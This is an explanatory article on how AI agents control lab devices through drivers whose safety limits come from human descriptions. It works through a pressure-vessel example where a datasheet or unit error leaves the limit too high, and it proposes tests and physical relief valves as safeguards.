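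An agent communicates with a device through a driver, the software that translates between a computer and the device. The user describes the device in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The description can include facts that are not in the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns the description into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced". The agent reads this file and then sends simple commands to read or set values.

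Anthropic's announcement does not give examples of these limits or explain whether the driver blocks a forbidden command or relies on the device to do so. But if a limit comes from a person's description, an error in that description can make the limit wrong.

Suppose an engineer describes the regulator that supplies vessel 4471, copying the 16 bar maximum from the datasheet, and the driver rejects any higher setting. If an agent misplaces a decimal point and requests 160 bar, the driver blocks the request. But if the vessel's wall is really 6 mm thick, the design limit is 15 bar, and the driver will still accept 16 bar.

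A limit that is too low would make the driver refuse normal commands, so someone would investigate, but one that is too high causes no trouble until it is needed. A mistake in units can make the limit too high. If the engineer enters 232, meaning psi, and the driver reads it as bar, the limit would almost never stop anything.

Feedback can correct some wrong descriptions. During testing, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could align the laser. The camera would have shown if the description gave the wrong direction for an adjustment, but a wrong wall thickness gives no such feedback.

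An agent can also misinterpret feedback. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to help Claude recognise that errors caused by foam in protein samples were physical problems and not software bugs. Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Enforced limits matter even more when an agent puts its commands into a script, as Claude did with the laser, because the device then runs without the agent reasoning about each step.

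The early results from Anthropic's partners concern speed and reliability. For example, the quantum computing company QuEra used MHS to build a controller that restores a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. The early results don't show what happens when a device description is wrong. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations during the preview and to publish its findings when it makes the standard open source. A useful test would put errors into the descriptions and record which ones the agent, the driver or a person catches.

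For vessel 4471, a better limit would be a relief valve that an inspector sets after measuring the wall. It would open at 15 bar even if the datasheet, the driver and the agent all had the limit as 16 bar. A valve ordered to match that datasheet would open at 16 bar.
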